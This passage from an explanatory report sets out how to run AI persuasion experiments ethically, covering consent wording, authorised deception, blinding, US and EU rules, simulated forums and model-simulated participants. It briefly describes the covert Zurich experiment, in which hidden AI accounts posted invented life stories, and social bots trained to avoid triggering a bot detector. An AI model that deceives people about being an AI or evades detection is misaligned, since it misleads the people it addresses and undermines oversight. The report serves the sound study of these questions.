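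Other experiments mostly had similar results. Woodley and colleagues describe a study in which Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments and told some participants the hypothesis, which did not change the results. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports that the study had more than 12,000 participants. A meta-analysis by Coles and colleagues did find a demand effect of about 0.21 standard deviations, but mostly in small studies of students who met the researcher in person, and it was weaker online.

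Wording can strongly affect how participants respond. When de Quidt and colleagues told online participants "You will do us a favor if you do X", responses shifted by between 0.23 and 1.06 standard deviations, although a later team that used the same wording in other tasks found small and inconsistent effects. A persuasion study should therefore not thank people in advance for helping to show what AI can do. Participants may also act against what they think researchers want to find. Players of violent video games played down their aggression when they believed that researchers wanted to link it to the games, and people who dislike AI may likewise refuse to admit that a chatbot persuaded them.

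None of these experiments involved a persuasive conversation, so a researcher who wants to be sure has to vary the stated purpose within the persuasion study. The researcher could tell half the participants that the study examines whether the conversation changes their mind, and tell the other half only that it is about how people discuss politics. Each half needs its own control group, which makes four groups. With a standard deviation of 27 points and a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers, detecting a 2-point demand effect takes about 2,060 people per group, or 8,230 in all. Detecting a 4-point effect takes a quarter as many.

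Demand is another reason to trust a comparison between two persuaders more than the absolute size of an effect. People in a neutral chat about a topic such as gardening have no reason to guess that the researcher wants their view on taxes to change, so demand raises only the persuaded group's answers. When one group argues with an AI and another with a canvasser, both have the same reason to give the answer they think the researcher wants, so most of the bias cancels out.

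## Withholding whether the partner is an AI

Unlike demand effects, beliefs about the partner may not cancel out when researchers compare an AI persuader with a human one. If persuadees recognise the AI, its measured lead over human persuaders includes persuadees' reaction to talking with a machine. Covert testers treat that reaction as a reason for secrecy. With partial blinding, which can be done in several ways, researchers can instead tell people about the study and withhold only whether their partner is an AI.

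### What to tell participants

| What researchers say about the partner | What participants agree to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI system | The study as it is | Does not represent hidden AI accounts |
| It may be a person or an AI system | Not knowing which | Makes everyone think about AI, including people who talk with a person |
| Nothing | The conversation, but not the silence | Many people may assume that the partner is a person |
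| It is a person, when it is an AI system | A study that differs from the description | The researchers lie, and participants find out only at the end |
| Something incomplete or false, after a warning | Being misled, without knowing how | The warning may make people suspicious |

Saying nothing about whether the partner is an AI can also mislead people. *A randomized, controlled, equivalence study of authorized versus non-authorized deception* (Gogtay, Kuyare and colleagues, 2020) cites the ethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller, who define deception as communication that produces false beliefs, whether through false statements or withheld facts. *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was written by AI*, a Samoa News article by one of the researchers, describes experiments in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology.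 Participants who were told that AI had written the message often thought the sender lazy or insincere, while those told nothing about the author liked the sender as much as those told that a person had written it.

The second option, "a person or an AI system", involves no deception and is the best default for comparing AI with human persuaders. It also respects a limit universities place on deception. According to the University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024), researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Some people may refuse on principle to discuss politics with a machine, and this wording lets them decline.

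A team that wants to tell participants less about the AI can first estimate how many people would decline if they knew. It describes the study to two random groups from the same panel, mentions the AI to only one group, and asks everyone whether they would take part. Detecting a drop in willingness from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 people per group, but each person answers only one question.

### Wording for authorised deception

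Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, proposed authorised deception for experiments in which doctors mislead people about the treatment they are getting. In their sample form, the investigators tell people that they have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study, that valid results depend on this, that an ethics committee has checked the description of the main risks, and that an explanation will follow. Miller and colleagues criticise vaguer wording, such as the warning in one drug experiment that some information "may be inaccurate", when the researchers lied to people in two of its four groups.

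A version for a persuasion study could read:

> You will have a text conversation about a political issue and answer questions before and after it. The other party may try to change your mind. We will not describe every part of this study accurately beforehand, and some participants will receive false information. We are doing this because full information could change how people respond. An independent ethics committee has reviewed the study and confirmed that this form describes its main risks. You can stop at any time without losing your payment. At the end, we will explain what we withheld or misstated, and you can then ask us to delete your answers. Do you agree to take part on these terms?

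The form uses the phrase "some participants" because a randomised study usually misleads only some of them. It does not say that the untrue information concerns the partner, because that would reveal the secret. If the researchers withhold facts but state nothing false, they should remove the clause about untrue information. Brown University says that for many studies, researchers need only tell people that they will not explain some parts of the study until the end.

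### The United States rule

US federal rules on human research apply to work that a federal agency conducts or supports. One of the exemptions, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), covers "benign behavioral interventions", and many short persuasion experiments could qualify. As eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the online text of the rules, sets out, a study has to meet these conditions:

- The participants are adults who agree beforehand to the intervention and to the collection of their data.
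- The researchers collect spoken or written responses, or audio or video recordings.
- The intervention is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It is unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting effect, and the researchers have no reason to expect offence or embarrassment.
- The data do not readily identify people, or disclosure would not damage them, or a review board (the US term for an ethics committee) checks the privacy protections.

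Part (iii) adds that if researchers deceive people about the nature or purposes of the research, the exemption applies only if those people have authorised the deception. They must have agreed to take part after being told that they would be unaware of these or misled about them. The rule does not ban deception without this agreement, but the study loses the exemption and has to satisfy the ordinary requirements, including those on when a board may waive consent.

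HHS (2017), the US health department, published an advisory committee's interpretation of the rule, with examples. In a restaurant study, people who book a table agree to complete a survey and are told that researchers will explain some aspects only afterwards. The researchers then vary whether the bill suggests a tip, and the committee says this study qualifies. A study using a simulated dating app on which every student faces rejection does not, even if the students know about the deception, because many would feel humiliated. Filming pedestrians while changing the timing of a crossing signal does not qualify either, unless they agree in advance. A covert test on a forum also does not qualify, because its participants have not agreed in advance.

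The committee takes "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. A single 14-minute political conversation would fit, but a US study using the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford design probably would not, because the people being persuaded could return for more conversations. A follow-up survey months later would not affect the exemption, since the time limit applies to the intervention and not to data collection. The topic also matters, because a researcher would struggle to call the intervention harmless if the AI argued against vaccination.

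### The European duty to disclose AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act, this duty applies from 2 August 2026, so a team starting a study now has to consider it.

The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A chatbot that a university builds for one experiment seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a chatbot that relies on a commercial model does, because the model was not developed solely for research. According to the Act's introductory recitals, other AI systems remain subject to its rules when researchers use them. A separate exemption for testing products before their release does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company could not use it to try an unlabelled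 chatbot on the public.

Where the duty to disclose applies, authorised deception probably does not satisfy it, because the Act makes no general exception for people who agree not to know. Telling participants that the partner may be an AI is probably not enough either. A team working in the EU should therefore get a written legal opinion on the research exemption before deciding to withhold whether the partner is an AI. Ethics review and data protection law apply whether or not the research is exempt.

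### Whether the warning changes the results

The main scientific objection to authorised deception is that people who expect a trick will look for it. Miller and colleagues describe two early tests. In 1974, Holmes and Bennett told psychology students to expect painful electric shocks, which never came. Students warned that a few experiments use deception were as anxious as the others, and their pulse and breathing rates were similar. In 1986, Wiener and Erker gave 68 students transcripts from a rape trial, with either the true verdict or a false one. Warning half the students that the researchers might misinform them did not change how they assigned responsibility. But Miller and colleagues point out that psychology students may expect deception anyway. The 1974 warning also did not say that that study would use deception.

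In *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, Martin and Katz tested the wording that Miller and colleagues had proposed. They randomly assigned 40 people, mostly students, to a consent form with or without that wording. Everyone then received two identical moisturising creams and believed one was a painkiller. The researchers secretly lowered the heat during early trials of the "painkiller" so that it seemed to work, then used the same heat for both creams.

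On a scale from 0 to 10, the fake painkiller reduced pain by 1.05 points among people who had read the warning and by 1.40 among those who had not. The difference of 0.35 is not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about -0.9 to 1.6, so the data are compatible with the warning removing the whole placebo effect. The study would have needed about 120 people per group, instead of 20, to reliably detect a warning that halved the effect. It is similarly uncertain whether the warning affected suspicion, since 9 of the 20 people who read it wondered whether the painkiller was real, compared with 7 of the 20 who had not read it.

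The larger dental study by Gogtay and colleagues gives more reason for caution. The researchers analysed 217 patients in Mumbai who had a wisdom tooth removed. All received the same painkiller, labelled either "expensive" or "inexpensive". Half had signed a form saying the researchers would deceive them in some way. Patients with and without this warning reported similar pain, but they differed in their use of extra painkillers.

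| Consent form | Took extra medication, "inexpensive" label | Took extra medication, "expensive" label |
|---|---|---|
| Warned of deception | 30.4% | 12.5% |
| Not warned | 30.0% | 34.5% |

The label made a statistically significant difference only among patients who had read the warning. Gogtay and colleagues conclude that authorised deception "may not be truly sterile". They may be right, but the proper test is whether the label's effect differed between the two groups. The gap between the "inexpensive" and "expensive" labels was 17.9 percentage points with the warning and -4.5 without it. The 95% interval for the 22.4-point difference between these gaps runs from about -1 to 46, so chance could explain it.

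Nobody in either study refused to join after reading the warning, and 94 of the 112 dental patients who had read it said that it was good to know. Of the 105 patients who had not read it, 66 would have preferred a warning. In Martin and Katz's study, only 3 of the 20 unwarned participants wished that they had known.

A vague warning is more likely to reveal what is being withheld in a persuasion study than in a placebo study. Before a pain experiment, it may lead people to suspect many things, but before an online chat, it may immediately make them think of AI. Researchers can test whether the warning changes the AI's effect by randomising who sees it. With the standard deviation and correlation used earlier, detecting a 3-point change in that effect would take about 910 people in each of four groups: warned and unwarned, each with a persuasive and a neutral chat. The unwarned groups would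 need a consent form that is accurate without the warning, which is possible if the researchers withhold only the study's exact purpose.

### Separating the text from the label

An AI persuader can differ from a human one in what it writes and in what people believe about it. Placebo researchers face the same problem with drugs, and Miller and colleagues describe their solution, the balanced placebo design. Some people get the drug and some a placebo, and within each group half hear the truth and half hear the opposite. Here is the same design for persuasion, with made-up effects in percentage points:

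| Actual persuader | Participants hear "person" | Participants hear "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 7 |
| AI | 10 | 11 |

The AI's text adds 4 points in either column, and the belief that the partner is AI adds 1 point in either row. A study that labelled every partner truthfully would compare 6 with 11 and find a 5-point lead for the AI, but it couldn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Two of the four groups are told something false about their partner, so this design needs authorised deception.

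Most experiments on AI labels use only AI-written messages and vary what participants are told about the author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o on one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some read nothing about the author. The researchers described the study as an opinion survey and revealed its purpose and the true author at the end. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. The AI label reduced the effect by 1.04 points compared with the human label (95% interval from a reduction of 2.89 to an increase of 0.80) and made almost no difference compared with no label.

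This rules out a large penalty for labelling, at least for a single text on a subject few people feel strongly about. The researchers chose such subjects because they needed persuasive messages. But older participants reacted 3.13 points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, a PsyPost news report, describes a similar result for dialogue, in which talking with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* lists studies in which labels did matter. In one, people preferred vaccine messages that they did not think came from AI. In another, people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human label.

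Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports an effect in the opposite direction. He and his colleague Jung had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking with an AI chatbot and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who believed their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants said that an AI has no real opinion or has a fixed one, so trying to persuade it seems pointless.

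Tomaino gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and exercise times are a low-stakes subject. A link between arguing less and changing one's mind also does not prove that arguing less causes the change. Researchers could test this by requiring some participants to raise an objection in every reply. If the label then made no difference to those participants, the explanation would be much stronger.

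### Why the findings pull in different directions

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Several that found a penalty asked people to judge the message or its author, and people can think less of an author while still accepting the argument. The experiments with apologies did not measure persuasion.

The effect of a label also depends on the format. Participants in the study by Gallegos and colleagues read a text and had no one to reply to, so a label could not make them argue back less. In a conversation, a label can lower trust and also make people argue back less. If lower trust reduces persuasion by 2 points and less arguing raises it by 2 points, the label's net effect is zero although both effects are real. An AI label probably weakens a personal apology more than a factual case for a policy, because an apology's value depends on the sender's effort.

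A label also works only if people notice it. Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin of the University of Michigan, writing in The Media Online, describe an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. The first had no advertising, the second inserted undisclosed advertisements based on the conversation, and the third labelled its sponsored suggestions. Half of the people shown labelled advertisements said they noticed no advertising language. Many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions, and many preferred the chatbots with advertising, although those chatbots performed 3% to 4% worse on many tasks.

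Those participants knew they were in a study and using an AI. They did not know the study was about advertising, and the second group did not know the chatbot was trying to sell them anything. Contrary to the Zurich team's argument, then, people who know they are in a study can still be unaware of an attempt to persuade them.

Tomaino's result also reverses the covert testers' reasoning about the AI itself. If people argue less with a partner they know is an AI, an experiment that hides the AI may understate how persuasive an openly labelled chatbot is.

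### Checking that the blinding held

Partial blinding can fail without the researcher knowing. In the Institute and Oxford experiments, the AI's long replies arrived faster than any person could type, so many persuadees may have recognised it as an AI. When the researchers limited the AI's length and speed, persuadees rated it 7.5 points more human-like. The limit therefore changed how persuadees saw their partner as well as how much information they received. If Tomaino is right, persuadees may have argued more with the slower AI, which could explain part of its weaker effect. But the researchers' evidence on factual claims suggests that information mattered more.

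The usual check has three steps, and it comes after the final attitude question and before the debriefing:

1. Ask an open question, such as whether anything about the conversation seemed unusual. This comes first because later questions give the secret away.
2. Ask whether the partner was a person or an AI system, with "don't know" as a possible answer.
3. Ask when any suspicion began and whether it affected the person's answers, as Martin and Katz did about their fake painkiller.

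A group's score is the share who guess correctly minus the share who guess wrongly. In Gallegos and colleagues' group without a label, 31% correctly thought that AI had written the message and 39% thought that a person had. The score is -8 points, close to the zero expected from guessing. Researchers need the score for every group. Suppose 65% of people guess "person" and 20% guess "AI", whether their partner is a person or an AI. The human group then scores 45 points and the AI group scores -45. Both scores come from the same tendency to assume the partner is a person, but the human group's score alone would suggest that its members could tell.

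Dropping people who guessed correctly or did not believe a label undoes the randomisation. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who doubted their label, the AI label's disadvantage grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points, but part of that growth may come from differences between the people who remained in each group. A better method keeps everyone and divides the label's effect by how much the label changed belief. Of the people shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Of those shown the human label, 89.3% believed it, so at most 10.7% thought the author was AI. The AI label therefore raised the share of people who thought AI wrote the message by at least 84 percentage points. Dividing 1.04 by 0.84 gives a disadvantage of about 1.2 points for believing that AI wrote the message. This assumes that the label affects attitudes only by changing that belief.

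A participant's guess about whether the partner was an AI is also weak evidence of what they thought during the conversation. People who found the arguments impressive may decide afterwards that only an AI could have produced them, in which case the persuasion caused the guess.

The Institute and Oxford researchers did not ask persuadees to guess whether their partner was an AI. Most persuadees took part in several conversations, and the question could have made them suspicious in later ones. A study with one conversation per person avoids this problem. In a study with several, researchers can ask a random subset of people after their first conversation and not invite them back. Asking 400 people who talked with the AI would be enough to estimate the share who recognised it to within about 5 percentage points.

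## Building a simulated forum for consenting participants

Partial blinding is easier to maintain on a forum than in a private chat, where a participant has only one partner to suspect. Forum participants can know that some accounts belong to AI systems without knowing which ones. A forum is also closer to the setting the Zurich team wanted to study, because replies compete in public and people have time to think before they answer. Researchers can recreate this setting for consenting participants on a site they control.

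### From mock pages to working forums

The simplest version is a survey that shows participants screenshots of posts or a made-up feed and asks for their reactions. It costs little and gives researchers exact control over what people read, but nobody can reply to the posts.

In an interactive replica, participants can post, comment and like. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025) describes an experiment in which each person used a separate copy of a simulated site where 30 AI agents debated universal basic income. The agents had produced a history of posts, comments and likes before anyone arrived. This design lets researchers set the balance of opinion on the site and prevents participants from influencing each other. Because it has no human persuaders, it cannot show whether an AI system persuades better than a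 person.

Other experiments put people in groups. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), groups of about five spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. An AI system introduced arguments the group had not considered, and in some arms the researchers labelled it as an AI moderator or an AI participant.

A private server can run for longer. For *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024), researchers set one up with Mastodon, open-source software for running a social network similar to Twitter, and people on it met accounts run by GPT-4 Turbo. Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner also used Mastodon for LLMs Among Us, in which 36 people and 30 AI accounts discussed politics. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024) reports that the AI accounts wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 replies, or about 86 each, compared with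 13 per person. A researcher who wants people to write most of the posts has to limit how often the AI accounts post.

### Tools for building one

Researchers rarely need to build a platform from scratch. *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025) introduces a platform of that name and lists several others. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) released the code for their PersuasionTrace platform under an open licence.

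| Tool | What it can reproduce | What it cannot reproduce without extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Mastodon | Posts, replies, likes and follows over days or weeks | Long arguments, since the default limit is 500 characters, and deltas |
| Public Discourse Sandbox | Online discussion among people and AI accounts | The audience of an established site |
| Deliberate Lab, from Google's People + AI Research group | Discussions between people and language models | A forum that members visit when they feel like it |
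| PersuasionTrace | A private conversation by text or voice, with a measure of opinion after every message | Rival replies |
| Outer Limits, an extension for the Chrome browser | A Reddit page with content that the researchers have changed | Live replies from other members |
| Chirper | A social network of AI accounts | Human persuadees |

Mastodon's default limit of 500 characters matters for a study of argument because it allows only about 80 to 100 words, while Anthropic's commissioned arguments ran to about 250. *Public Discourse Sandbox* distinguishes mock sites built for testing from research platforms that their builders hope people will use every day. Platforms in daily use would be more realistic, but they have to attract users first.

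### A Reddit thread that only looked live

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, used Outer Limits to make a simulated discussion look like part of Reddit. They recruited Americans who already had Reddit accounts and obtained their informed consent. Participants logged in to Reddit, installed the extension and opened what appeared to be a discussion of updated COVID-19 vaccines.

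The researchers had prepared the whole discussion beforehand. ChatGPT had written the post, its three comments and the usernames, and Claude had written the output of an AI assistant that appeared beside them. The extension displayed all this on the participant's own computer. Anything participants wrote went only to the study's records, so nobody on Reddit saw it. Participants believed the thread was live and that they were testing whether the extension was useful. At the end, the researchers explained what they had simulated and why.

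The study ran in July 2026, took about 30 minutes and paid $6.50. Of the 283 people who supplied data, the researchers excluded 11 who failed an attention check and two whose page had not loaded properly, which left 270. The experiment was about trust rather than persuasion. An assistant that displayed three functions seemed more versatile than one that displayed a single function, but explaining its output did not make it seem more intelligent.

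Its method could also be used to study persuasion. A researcher could place an AI-written or human-written comment among the others and ask participants for their opinions before and after reading. Participants would see a familiar site in their own browser, and harmful or false comments would never reach the public. However, participants would be reading someone else's thread rather than defending a view they had posted themselves.

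Letting participants post would bring the study closer to r/ChangeMyView, but it would also make the deception more serious. They would believe that they had shared an opinion with thousands of strangers and that some of those strangers had replied. Mao and colleagues revealed the simulation only at the end. A team that lets participants post should warn them beforehand that the study involves deception, as authorised deception requires, and ask them before the debriefing whether they believed the thread was live.

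### Living alongside AI accounts for several days

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on DartPost, a replica of a social media site. The organisers recruited 225 people in the United States, who gave informed consent. They also created 80 AI-controlled accounts, or bots, divided among four campaigns, one of which promoted a 2% tax on fortunes above $50 million. The bots' software had learned by trial and error when to post, follow, like or stay quiet to spread its message without triggering an automatic bot detector.

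Participants were supposed to use the site for at least 30 minutes a day. Each evening they gave their views on the four campaign topics and reported any accounts they suspected of being bots, with a bonus for accuracy. Only 86 of the 225 took an active part, and 32 of those did so every day.

La Gatta and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well people detected bots. The score combines the share of reported accounts that were bots with the share of bots that people reported, and a perfect score is 1. Men scored 0.454 and women 0.435. If the score covers all 305 accounts on the site, neither group did much better than someone who reported every account as a bot, who would have scored 0.42.

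Differences among other groups were larger, but they are hard to interpret. Native English speakers scored 0.516 and others 0.153. The 72 people with at least a master's degree scored 0.068, and the 14 without one scored 0.542. Weighted by group size, the scores for men and women average 0.45, while those for the two education groups average 0.15. These averages would match if both sets of scores were simple averages over the same 86 people. The scoring method clearly matters, and the group differences are a weak basis for predicting who will recognise an AI account.

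*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) describes a smaller forum experiment with 221 students at an American university, who took part for extra course credit. Over four days in November 2026, the students discussed Thanksgiving memories in nine threads. Three threads had no AI accounts, three had generic ones, and three had AI accounts with a personality and writing style modelled on Reddit users. Each thread with AI had four AI accounts, and after every two human comments the software gave one of them a chance to reply. The accounts had ordinary display names and no AI label, but every student had read in the consent form that AI might take part.

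Afterwards, 66% of the students who had shared a thread with generic AI accounts thought that somebody there was an AI, as did 64% of those in threads with AI personalities and 61% of those in threads with no AI. Their suspicions were therefore almost no help in telling whether AI was present. But with about 70 answers per condition, the interval around the five-point gap between generic AI accounts and no AI runs from about -11 to 21 points, so the study could have missed a moderate ability to recognize AI.

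The share of posters who received no reply fell from 63% without AI to 27% with generic AI accounts and 21% with AI accounts given personalities. Students also wrote about a wider range of things when AI took part, although each condition had only three threads, and comments within a thread influence one another. Students usually posted again if they received a reply within five minutes, but had typically left if it came later. A persuasion study on a forum therefore has to bring posters back to read their replies, or its results will mostly reflect who was online.

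Participants recognised the bot more often in a third experiment, described in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025). They could choose whom to follow, and some of them shared the network with a bot. Of these, 51% later reported having interacted with a bot, compared with 22% of the control group. The 29-point difference measures recognition better than the 51% alone. The bot was still influential, and the group that shared a network with it moved towards more accurate beliefs.

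These studies suggest that participants can stay blinded on a forum, but how researchers ask about AI affects how much people look for it. Members of DartPost had to report suspected AI accounts every day and could earn money for being right, which would make people more watchful.

### Realism, control and compliance

Condom-Tibau and colleagues compared the main types of social media experiment on nine properties, using a three-level scale. They assigned the scores by discussion among themselves, so the scores are informed opinions about broad types, not measurements. The table gives their reasoning on the three properties that matter most for choosing between a replica and a covert test. Compliance means following ethical standards, the law and platform rules.

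| Type of experiment | Realism | Control | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with mock posts | Low | High | Consent and ethics review are easy to arrange |
| Replica of a social media site | Closer to real behaviour, but still artificial | High | Consent and ethics review are easy to arrange |
| Browser extension on a live site | Real site, altered by the researchers | Low, since the extension changes only the display | Partly depends on the site |
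| Hidden accounts on a live site | High | Low | Low |
| Experiment by the platform itself | High | High | Follows platform rules, but usually lacks explicit consent |
| Simulation without people | Low | High | Involves no participants |

The Zurich experiment used hidden accounts, and its history illustrates why that approach scores low on control. Reddit hid many of the team's comments, and posters deleted more than half of the posts. On a replica, researchers decide what happens to accounts and comments, and they can still follow up with a participant who deletes a post. But they lose the site's size and established community, and they have to pay for every participant.

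None of the types that Condom-Tibau and colleagues scored combines high realism with at least medium scores for control, compliance, reproducibility and independence from the platform. They think experiments on live platforms with open technology could fill that gap. They deliberately did not compare combinations of types, which may suit persuasion research well. Mao and colleagues, for instance, used a browser extension to display a simulated discussion inside a real site, which gave them the control that a replica offers.

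A forum that runs for days loses some of a replica's usual advantages because members read one another's threads, so an AI reply written for one person may also change another's opinion. The comparison by Condom-Tibau and colleagues does not cover participants' welfare or the burden on them, so a study could score high for compliance without treating people well.

### A two-week panel with ChangeMyView's rules

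Suppose a team wants to know whether AI replies change more minds than replies by skilled people on a forum like r/ChangeMyView. It sets up a private forum with the same basic rules, including deltas, and recruits 450 adults who already use Reddit.

At sign-up, before the forum opens, each member writes two posts on different subjects, with reasons, and rates their agreement with each opinion from 0 to 100. This protects the starting measurement from anything that members later read on the forum. It also gives the AI system and the human writers the text in advance. The software publishes one post per member in each week and randomly assigns it to an arm:

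- In the AI arm, the software adds one AI-written reply, which argues honestly and claims no personal history.
- In the human arm, it adds one reply from a paid writer with experience of debate or of the real forum.
- In the comparison arm, it adds nothing, and the post receives only the replies that other members choose to write.

Both kinds of added reply appear one hour after the post, which removes the head start that the Zurich accounts had. Each member also writes ten replies to other people's posts over the two weeks. The team pays members for posts, replies and questionnaires, but not for reading the replies to their own posts, so their attention to those replies is closer to what it would be on an ordinary forum. The software can record whether they opened each reply.

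The consent form could read:

> We built this private forum to study how people change their minds. Over two weeks, you will post two of your opinions and reply to other members, who will argue against what you post. AI systems run some of the accounts, and some replies aim to persuade you. Replies may contain mistakes. We will not tell you which accounts are AI until the study ends. We will then show you who wrote the replies to your posts and correct any false claims we have found. Only members and the research team can read the forum. We will ask for your opinions before and after other members reply. You can delete a post or leave at any time, and we will pay you for what you have done. Do you agree to take part?

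This text contains no false statement, so the team does not need the separate wording for authorised deception. Members know the study is about changing minds, which may cause demand effects, but these should be similar in the AI and human arms.

The main outcome is the change in agreement 48 hours after the post, reported privately. The delta is a second outcome. Unlike on the real forum, members who award one say whether the reply made them give up the view, qualify it or only concede a good point. The private questionnaire also asks which replies, if any, affected their opinion, because some people may prefer not to say so publicly. Posters who delete a thread stay in the analysis and still receive the questionnaire, and if they awarded no delta, the post is counted as one without a delta.

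The 900 posts give each arm 300. Assuming the standard deviation of 27 points and the correlation of 0.8 used earlier, detecting a four-point difference between two arms takes about 257 posts per arm, so the study can lose about 14% of its final answers and still detect that difference. The analysis has to account for each member appearing twice. With 300 posts per arm, the study can distinguish a delta rate of 5% from about 11% but not from 8%, so the attitude scale is the main outcome.

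If the panel were as inactive as the one on DartPost, the team would have to recruit about 1,180 people to get 450 active members. Paying for each completed task instead of daily attendance should help keep members active. Paying 450 members £12 an hour for four hours of work each would cost £21,600, excluding writers and software.

The design poorly reproduces the competition between replies on a real forum. If each member writes ten replies, the average post gets five that compete with the added reply, whereas posts in the *ARGUS* archive drew about 50 comments. Matching that would take 100 replies from every member. The team can instead steer members so that half the posts get two replies and half get eight, then measure how much the effect of the added reply shrinks as the number of competing replies grows. This shows the direction and rough size of the change, but extending it from eight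 competing replies to 50 would be guesswork.

Adding AI members would raise the number of rivals, but they would not behave like people. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue 120 real Reddit discussions. Its comments averaged 79 words, against 34 for people, and they were friendlier and much more alike. Giving the model a range of personalities brought the length down to 36 words but closed only about a quarter of the gap in variety. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers failed to pick out the human Reddit conversation in 39% of cases. Those who explained how they spotted the AI version often mentioned its politeness, its formality and how readily its characters agreed. A strong reply might look better than it should if its rivals all make similar points.

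A fourth arm could test AI replies with invented life stories. The Zurich comments included such stories, and nobody has been able to separate their effect from that of the arguments. The fourth arm would need another 300 posts, or 150 more members. The consent form would have to warn members of deliberate falsehoods, and the team should not invent experiences such as rape or abuse, which could upset members who have lived through them.

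### Replacing the participants with models

A team could also use language models in place of the people being persuaded, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-4.5. Models don't need to be paid and can't be harmed. The substitution is useful only if simulated people change their minds as real people do, which two studies from 2026 tested.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Participants read three comments from r/ChangeMyView on each topic, then gave their views again on a five-point scale. For each participant, the researchers also had six models read the same comments while playing a person with the same age, personality and other traits.

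When the models knew the participant's starting view, five of the six showed no significant overall lean in either direction. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so a model can show no lean and still predict individuals poorly. GPT-5 Mini's average prediction was almost exactly right, but its predictions of individuals' final answers were off by 0.82 points on average. Across the six models, the average error ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points, which is large on a 1-to-5 scale. Before using such a model, a researcher should check whether it beats the simple prediction that nobody changes their mind.

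The models' opinions also shifted more often than people's but by smaller steps, and most models gave too many neutral answers. They did not predict which comments people found convincing, although a persuasion test needs to choose the most convincing reply. Without the participant's starting view, the models failed altogether, even with demographic and personality details.

This is especially a problem in simulated forums where models read, update their opinions and post again over many rounds. Even if the first round starts from real people's opinions, each later round starts from the models' own answers, which are already somewhat wrong. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift".

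Moore and colleagues had participants talk with GPT-5 and rate their agreement after each of its messages. In the 84 conversations that the researchers grouped by how opinion moved, about half the participants hardly changed their opinions. The others shifted a lot early on and then partly moved back.

The researchers then built three kinds of simulated persuadee. The first was a language model told to play the part. The second was the same kind of model with a written description of how a person's beliefs on the topic depend on each other. The third was a Bayesian network, which stores related beliefs as linked probabilities and updates them by a fixed rule. In that version, a language model only split the persuader's message into separate arguments and wrote the reply.

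To test the simulated persuadees, the researchers included a persuader that only repeated a sentence such as "This proposition is true", followed by the claim. They ranked it against five leading AI models by how far each shifted the persuadees' views.

| Simulated persuadee | How human its behaviour looked, out of 100 | Rank of the repeating persuader among six |
|---|---|---|
| Language model playing a part | 64.7 | 2nd |
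| Language model with a description of linked beliefs | 64.2 | 1st |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 6th |

Real participants scored 80.0 for human-like behaviour. In one case, the repeating persuader raised the ordinary language model's agreement on internet censorship from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's actual arguments left it at 3%.

Simulated persuadees can make even a comparison between two persuaders unreliable, because they may be swayed by something that would not persuade a person. A developer who used an ordinary model to simulate persuadees when choosing among AI systems could therefore pick one that is good at persuading models rather than people.

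The Bayesian network did better, but the evidence is preliminary. Another language model scored how human-like the behaviour was. When the researchers compared the simulations with the outcomes of individual people who had started from similar beliefs, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the two language models. The network also needs a separate map of beliefs for each topic, which Moore and colleagues accept may be impractical on a large scale.

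Simulated members are still useful for preparing the two-week panel, because researchers can use them to check whether the software assigns posts correctly, whether the AI persuader breaks the forum's rules and how often it makes false claims, all before a person reads anything. But simulated members can also raise questions of consent. Chakraborty and colleagues built their AI personalities from the writing of real Reddit users and included examples of those users' comments, so a team that copies the method owes those users the same care it owes people whose archived debates it studies.

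## Running an experiment with a community's permission

A forum that a research team builds itself lacks the shared habits that make a real forum work. To use a real forum without deceiving its members, the team first needs the consent of the community as a whole.

### What the moderators wanted

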